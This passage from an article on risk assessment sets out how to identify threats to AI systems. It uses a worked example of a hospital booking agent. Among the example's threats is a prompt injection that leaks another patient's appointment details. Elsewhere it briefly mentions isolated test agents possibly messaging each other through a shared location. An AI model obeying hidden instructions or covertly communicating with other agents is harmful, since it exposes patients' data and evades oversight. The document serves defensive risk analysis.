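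The teams in the experiment also seem to have built on whichever report they had just read. Teams with the network's report listed 3.5 risks on average in the category for failures and limitations of the AI itself, and the other teams listed none. Teams with the practitioners' report listed slightly more privacy and security risks. Every team started with a report, though, so the experiment can't show whether either list made people overlook threats they would otherwise have found.

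Real sessions also miss threats, because people can describe only what they have experienced or can imagine, and organisers often can't recruit those most at risk. This experiment included no mental health clinicians or social workers. Simulated people are easier to recruit, but a model playing a parent may produce a caricature of one. Zhou and colleagues recommend the simulation as preparation for sessions with real people, and warn against giving its output to auditors or regulators as evidence from stakeholders.

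### Whether models repeat the published lists

A language model has probably read many public threat libraries during training. If a team asks it for threats and gets back prompt injection, bias and data leaks, the model may be recalling those lists instead of analysing the system. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which models tended to give generic answers, such as privacy and bias, when asked about AI risks. The low novelty score for the single prompt fits this, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled its answers from those lists.

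Some tools deliberately rely on published lists. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for privacy threats in AI systems. It draws on the LINDDUN privacy framework and a set of attacks on AI models from about 30 publications. For each data flow in a system, the tool retrieves the seven most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which lists threats and labels each with its source.

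Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI on a face recognition login and a self-driving system. Since no expert had drawn up a list of correct answers, they compared its results with those of PILLAR, another tool that applies LINDDUN with a language model. PriMod4AI found between 77.5% and 85.2% of the combinations of data flow and privacy category that PILLAR had found. It also reported attacks that LINDDUN doesn't cover, but these were the kinds of attack in its second collection. The test therefore shows that a model can usefully apply a longer list to a particular system, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can find unlisted threats.

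Savaliya and colleagues also ran PriMod4AI with two different language models and found moderate to substantial agreement between them. This agreement is weak evidence that the threats are real or that the results are complete, because both models read passages from the same collections and the matching was loose. The researchers treated two threats as the same if their names shared more than a fifth of their words, so "data poisoning" would match "data leakage".

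A better test would use threats that the model can't have read about. Researchers could choose a system that had an incident after the model's training ended, describe the system without mentioning the incident, and see whether the model names it. They could also use a private system with an unusual weakness that only its staff know about. If the model did much worse on these than on famous incidents, it was probably recalling the famous ones.

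### The objection that open-ended work produces nonsense

People who prefer lists may object that open-ended analysis wastes time on far-fetched threats, whereas every entry in a good library has some evidence behind it. The available figures don't show how often analysts waste time this way. Zhou and colleagues report that the risks from their network were no less plausible than those from simpler methods. But they scored only risks that a practitioner had also thought of, which would have excluded most of the far-fetched ones.

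Tools that work from a list also produce irrelevant threats, since an entry can have good evidence behind it in general but not apply to the system being analysed. There are better figures for these tools. PILLAR suggests threats in all seven LINDDUN categories for every flow of data. After an analyst removed the irrelevant ones, 71.4% of the combinations of flow and category still had at least one threat for the face recognition system, and 82.6% did for the self-driving system.

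PriMod4AI's results are harder to interpret. Its published percentages imply that about 7% to 26% of the combinations it reported were absent from PILLAR's filtered results, depending on the system and the model. Some may be false alarms and others real threats that PILLAR missed. Nobody with the relevant expertise judged them, so they aren't evidence for or against the tool.

Missing a real threat can be far worse than considering an implausible one, which usually takes only a few minutes to reject. But the search still needs a limit. At five minutes each, 500 suggestions would take a team more than 40 hours to review, and by the end the team would probably be rejecting good ideas along with bad ones.

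Teams can also misjudge what is implausible. Microsoft points out that an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product with enough users. In early 2026, a reviewer could have checked whether one of OpenAI's isolated test agents was able to write to a place that another could read, even though the suggestion that they would message each other might have sounded absurd.

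## Combining a library with open-ended analysis

A team can use a threat library and open-ended analysis together, in this order:

1. Describe the system and the losses to avoid.
2. Have at least two people search for threats separately, without a library.
3. Go through the system together once, using guidewords.
4. Go through the library to catch what everyone forgot.
5. Compare the finds and estimate how many threats are missing.
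6. Examine combinations of the most serious threats.
7. Record the scope, the sources and anything the team excluded.
8. Name the events that will start a new search.
9. Send new threats to the library's maintainers.

Other industries already take most of these steps. Several are covered in both NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, and Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the Malaysian edition of the international standard IEC 31010. Neither document reports a trial of the whole sequence, so the case for it depends on evidence for the individual steps, which is limited for some of them. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed identifying unknown risks as an open problem for advanced AI.

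### An agent that books appointments

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read the messages that outpatients send through its website and to book, move or cancel their appointments. The agent can see the clinic calendar, referral letters and phone numbers. It confirms bookings by text message and passes anything urgent or confusing to a team of clerks, who work Monday to Friday.

The team draws the system, including the clerks, and lists three losses it wants to prevent: late treatment, private information reaching the wrong person, and wasted clinic time. The team bases every later step on this drawing, so anything missing from it will probably stay missing. NOPSEMA warns of "corporate blindness", such as assuming that systems and procedures always work as intended. The team would therefore do better to spend a morning watching the clerks than to copy the supplier's diagram.

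A booking clerk and a software engineer then each search alone for an hour. According to Standards Malaysia, groups produce fewer ideas than the same people working individually. In a group, people's ideas converge, they lose ideas while waiting to speak, and they make less effort. Searching separately also gives the team the two separate lists it will need for the estimate in step 5.

Both searchers write down what could happen, why, and with what result. NOPSEMA says that "corrosion" may be too vague unless the team also records where it can occur, under what circumstances and how fast. "Privacy breach" would be just as vague, and if both searchers wrote only that, nobody could tell whether they meant the same thing.

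| Threat | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| 1. A patient mentions chest pain while asking to move an appointment, and the agent simply moves it | Clerk and engineer |
| 2. The agent confuses two patients with similar names | Clerk and engineer |
| 3. The agent moves a consultation to a date before the scan it depends on | Clerk |
| 4. The agent texts a patient who asked for no texts, because clerks record such requests in a notes field it cannot see | Clerk |
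| 5. Someone hides an instruction in a message and obtains another patient's appointment details | Engineer |
| 6. The calendar fails halfway through a booking, and the agent confirms an appointment that does not exist | Engineer |
| 7. The agent passes on an urgent message on Friday evening, and nobody reads it until Monday | Guideword "late" |
| 8. The agent holds three slots for every patient who is choosing a date, so the clinic looks full | Guideword "more" |
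| 9. A 14-year-old writes in, and the agent texts the details to a parent's phone | Library |
| 10. The agent misreads messages in some languages more often, so those patients wait longer | Library |
| 11. Patients learn that the word "urgent" gets a faster reply and use it for routine requests | Patient representative, in an extra search |

The guideword pass makes the team look at parts of the system that interested neither searcher. The clerk and the engineer had both thought about whether the agent would recognise an urgent message, but not about what happened after it did. Applying "late" to the arrow from the agent to the clerks leads the team to ask about that. Standards Malaysia notes that guideword studies get repetitive, which makes it hard to concentrate, and that designers may struggle to look for problems in their own designs. One pass is therefore enough to begin with, and someone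 who did not design the agent should take part.

The team consults libraries only at this point, using PLOT4AI's questions and the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. A question about children leads the team to the 14-year-old, and the subdomain on unequal performance across groups leads it to the problem with languages. The language problem also shows that the team failed to list unequal access to care as a loss in step 1. The team adds that loss and checks the earlier threats against it.

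The library alone would have missed threats 3 and 4. A general entry on privacy would nominally cover the unwanted text, but only the clerks knew that they recorded requests not to be texted in the notes field. An unwanted text could endanger a patient whose violent partner reads her phone. Without the library, the team would not have considered children or languages before launching the agent, although everyone knew that the hospital treated children and people who speak little English.

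Because the example is invented, it shows how the steps fit together but not how often each would find something.

### Whether to keep searching

The clerk and the engineer each listed four threats, with two in common. The capture-recapture formula, which estimates a total from the overlap between two searches, gives 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8 threats. But the team already has ten by the end of step 4, so the estimate is too low. The two shared threats were probably the most obvious ones, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate.

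With lists this short, the estimate also depends heavily on each match. Counting one more pair of threats as a match would have lowered it to about 5, and counting one fewer would have raised it to 16. A team has good reason to keep searching if the estimate is high, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop.

The hospital therefore asks a patient representative to search for an hour without seeing the team's list. She finds four threats. Three are already on the list (the chest pain, the unwanted text and the Friday message), and the fourth is that patients will learn to write "urgent". Treating the team's ten threats as the first catch and her four as the second gives an estimated total of 10 × 4 ÷ 3, or about 13. The team now has 11, so perhaps two are missing, and at least one more search seems worthwhile.

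People also think of threats after the meeting. NOPSEMA suggests encouraging participants to send feedback during the following weeks. This takes almost no effort and gives people who kept quiet in the meeting another chance to contribute.

### Combinations, records and new searches

Eleven threats make 55 pairs. The team can shorten the work by starting with the most serious threats, and Microsoft advises setting priorities by impact alone. Multiplying impact by likelihood can make a rare but severe threat look unimportant. The team can then use likelihood to help choose a response, such as automatic safeguards for frequent failures and perhaps human review for rare, severe ones.

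Five serious threats make only ten pairs, but examining only those pairs would miss cases where a minor problem makes a serious one worse. The team should also ask which minor problems could aggravate each serious threat. For example, the unread Friday message is serious, while patients writing "urgent" too freely seems like a nuisance. If both happen, the clerks could arrive on Monday to 200 messages marked urgent, with the one from a patient with chest pain at number 140.

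NOPSEMA warns against dismissing a scenario like this one as two unlikely things going wrong at once. Major accidents usually result from a combination of factors, which operators had sometimes ruled out as "non-credible". The two problems here are also not independent, since patients have more reason to write "urgent" when they expect to wait all weekend.

The team then records its work in its risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want a register to show methods, assumptions, the scope of the search, and how the entries changed over time. The hospital's register would also name the edition of each library, so a later reader can tell which threats that edition did not yet include.

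The team should record why it excludes a threat. It leaves out telephone bookings because the agent does not handle them. If the hospital later connects the agent to the phone line, someone can see from the record that nobody has examined telephone bookings. The team should not exclude a threat merely because a safeguard exists. For example, the agent checks dates of birth to avoid confusing patients with similar names, but twins have the same date of birth and often similar names. As NOPSEMA explains, a safeguard may be weaker than people think, and may deteriorate if they forget why it matters.

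The register also records when to search again. NOPSEMA recommends a new search when a facility changes, after an accident or dangerous occurrence, when someone finds a weakness in a safeguard, and at fixed intervals. *Getting Started*, the Norwegian energy company Equinor's advice to its software teams, adds new integrations and new data flows to these triggers. The hospital would search again if the supplier replaced the model, if another clinic joined, or if a clerk reported something nobody had expected. It would also search every six months, because many small changes can together transform a system even if none seems important enough to prompt a search.

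Finally, the team rewrites its local findings in general terms so that other people can use them. For example, "the agent cannot see our notes field" becomes "the agent cannot see where staff record exceptions", which could also apply to a bank or a school. Sending the general version to a library's maintainers may help others find a problem they already have, as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack helped Anthropic. If the finding is a security flaw, the hospital should fix it before describing it in public.

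### Making "other" mean something

Some threats will remain unlisted however well the team searches. Many registers would cover these with a final row called "other" that nobody reviews later. Standards Malaysia accepts that an assessment will sometimes miss risks, and recommends a mechanism for capturing new ones and recognising early warning signs. For the hospital, that means giving the "other" row an owner, some working time, a share of the acceptable risk, and monitoring that can detect unexpected threats.

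The owner should be someone who hears about odd events and can act on them. The hospital chooses the head of the booking office, gives her two hours a week for the job, and lets her switch the agent off without asking anyone. The first sign of an unlisted threat is likely to be vague, and she might hesitate to act on it if she needed a committee's approval.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend "ample buffer" in the assessed risk to allow for unknown unknowns, but a team still has to decide how much is ample. One way is to run a trial and count the errors of kinds that nobody had listed. If clerks must approve every action the agent takes on its first 2,000 messages, and they catch four such errors, the rate is 20 per 10,000 messages.

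| Errors per 10,000 messages | If "other" counts as zero | If "other" reflects the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Listed threats, after fixes | 25 | 25 |
| Other | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 45 |
| Most the hospital will accept | 50 | 50 |

Adding the four errors to the team's list and fixing them does not justify setting "other" back to zero, which would make the agent appear to be at half the limit. The trial measured how often new kinds of error turned up, and fixing four of them does not show that others will stop turning up.

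Four surprises are also too few to estimate a rate reliably. The true rate could easily be twice as high, which would bring the total to 65 and put the agent over the limit. The hospital could run a longer trial, or start with one clinic and have clerks keep approving every cancellation.

An error rate doesn't measure how bad the worst surprise could be, so the hospital also needs limits on what the agent can do. Microsoft suggests giving a system as little access as possible and requiring human approval for risky or irreversible actions. If the agent can open only one patient's record at a time, it can't send a thousand records to a stranger at once. A limit like this protects against threats nobody has thought of, so it may be more useful than another week of searching for threats.

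Monitoring has to include conversations that look normal, because alarms for the eleven listed threats will mostly find those eleven. Each week, the owner reads 50 random conversations that set off no alarm. If an unlisted problem affects one conversation in 100, she has about a 39% chance of seeing it in the first week and 87% within four weeks. For a problem that affects one in 10,000, this sampling is nearly useless, and she has to rely on complaints and on the clerks, whom she asks every Friday what surprised them.

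### The case for opening the library first

Placing the library fourth is the most disputable choice in the procedure. NOPSEMA supports this order, saying that checklists "should only be used as a final check". They may omit hazards specific to one facility, and they do not encourage lateral thinking. Standards Malaysia similarly warns that ready-made categories direct thinking "along particular lines", so people might overlook something important.

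Other guidance starts with prompts. The Open University recommends that people who are struggling for ideas start with PLOT4AI's questions. O'Reilly's *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, a textbook chapter, says that simple methods such as brainstorming can work for a security expert, while more structured ones can work for people with other skills. The UK Ministry of Defence calls adequate preparation of a checklist "critical to achieve completeness" in a structured what-if session, although the checklist can include questions from experts who know the system but can't attend.

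The argument for starting novices with the library is serious. In *Fast, Cheap and Good*, Shostack (2021) borrows the psychologist Mihály Csíkszentmihályi's idea that people become anxious when a task is too hard for their skills and bored when it is too easy. A clerk who has never assessed software may find a blank sheet too hard. She might write nothing, decide that security is for engineers, and keep quiet about the notes field. Starting with the library would also help a team that is likely to run out of time, because the team would at least have covered the well-known threats.

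Novices do need a prompt, but it does not have to be a library. Shostack suggests asking people what worries them, or what would make a colleague phone them at 2 a.m. The clerk can answer both questions without knowing anything about security. Standards Malaysia also says general prompts usually encourage more creativity than specific ones. A team of novices could therefore start with questions like these and leave the library until later.

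Another reason to put the library last is that a team can still read it after an hour's thought but can't forget it after reading it. The experimental support for this is indirect. In Zhou and colleagues' study of chatbot risks, teams seemed to build on whichever report they had just read, and some of the air traffic specialists in Labunets and colleagues' study said they would brainstorm before opening a catalogue. Neither result shows that teams miss more threats when they read the library first. Reading it last seems the better default for a team that knows its system, but the evidence doesn't justify forbidding the other order.

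An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would choose a real system whose staff know of several weaknesses that no library describes. They would give teams of staff and teams of novices the same total time, and randomly assign each team to open a library either at the start or halfway through. If the teams that started with the library found just as many unlisted threats as the others, everyone might as well start with it. If starting with the library led novices to find more unlisted threats but staff to find fewer, the right order would depend on the team. The researchers would also have to weigh the threats by severity, because finding three more trivial threats doesn't make up for missing a dangerous one.

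### A half-day version

A company with five employees can't spend days on this for every product. The UK Ministry of Defence says the depth of hazard identification should be proportionate to the complexity and significance of the project. A tool that books meeting rooms needs less than one that books scans. Some useful methods are also quick. Shostack estimates that asking "What can go wrong?" takes a few minutes, with no training or preparation, and that a round of the Elevation of Privilege card game takes an hour.

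Three people could do a reduced version in three and a half hours:

| Minutes | What they do |
|---|---|
| 30 | Draw the system and list the losses |
| 30 | Search alone, starting from "What can go wrong?" |
| 45 | Apply three guidewords to the two riskiest flows |
| 45 | Read a library's headings, and only the entries that seem relevant |
| 20 | Compare the lists |
| 20 | Combine the three most serious threats in pairs |
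| 20 | Record exclusions, name an owner for "other" and set a date for the next search |

This takes 10.5 hours of work. The team drops most of the guideword pass, and it should not make a numerical estimate from three lists this short. It keeps the separate search and the library, which together found eight of the hospital's eleven threats. If time runs short, the library session is easier to shorten than the separate search, because someone can finish reading the library the next day.

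The hospital should not settle for half a day, but it could still use the short version to decide where to look harder, which is how Shostack hopes people will use fast methods. He also warns that people who dig deeper in a few places and happen to find nothing may become reluctant to do so again. A manager who judges each search by the number of threats it finds would make them more reluctant.

### What an auditor can check

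An auditor can check whether a team has answered every question in a library, but an open-ended search has no such list to check against. Standards Malaysia concedes that it is difficult to show that brainstorming has been comprehensive. A company that has to satisfy a regulator may therefore choose the library, even if it would find fewer risks that way.

Much of the search does leave evidence. NOPSEMA advises checking the participants' qualifications and knowledge of the facility, the methods and documents they used, and the time they had. The hospital could show the two original lists, the guideword notes and the reasons for each exclusion. If the clerk and the engineer had produced identical lists, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that they worked alone.

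The auditor can also test the result by asking someone who knows outpatient clinics, but has not seen the register, to spend two hours looking for threats. She then counts how many of that person's threats are already in the register. With the patient representative, the hospital would have scored three out of four before the threat she found was added. A score of one out of four would be a finding the auditor could report. This test has the weaknesses of any estimate based on overlap, and one outsider's list is a small sample, but it gives a team some reason to search properly, which a check of paperwork does not.

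### Deciding when to stop

Working through a checklist has a clear end, but open-ended analysis does not. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* says there will "always be another vulnerability or technical threat to find". A team that tried to find them all would never launch anything, while one that ignored the problem would stop at an arbitrary point, such as when people got tired.

The team can set a stopping rule before it starts, when nobody yet knows which answer would be convenient. Tosoni, Salo and Zio consider a set of scenarios comprehensive when the remaining uncertainty is too small to change the decision, which suggests a rule for the hospital. It keeps adding searchers, who each work for one hour, until one of them finds nothing that would change the launch plans. It also limits the extra searches to four. If the fourth still finds something important, the hospital postpones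 the launch or gives the agent fewer powers, because serious threats are still easy to find.

The patient representative's find does change the plans, since the hospital now has to arrange for someone to read urgent messages at weekends. The next searcher, an outpatient nurse, lists five threats that are all already in the register. The formula now gives 11 × 5 ÷ 5 = 11, which would mean that nothing is missing. The team should not trust that figure, because the nurse may have listed the five threats that come to mind most easily. But her search gives the team no reason to change the launch, so they stop searching and leave any remaining threats to the owner of "other".
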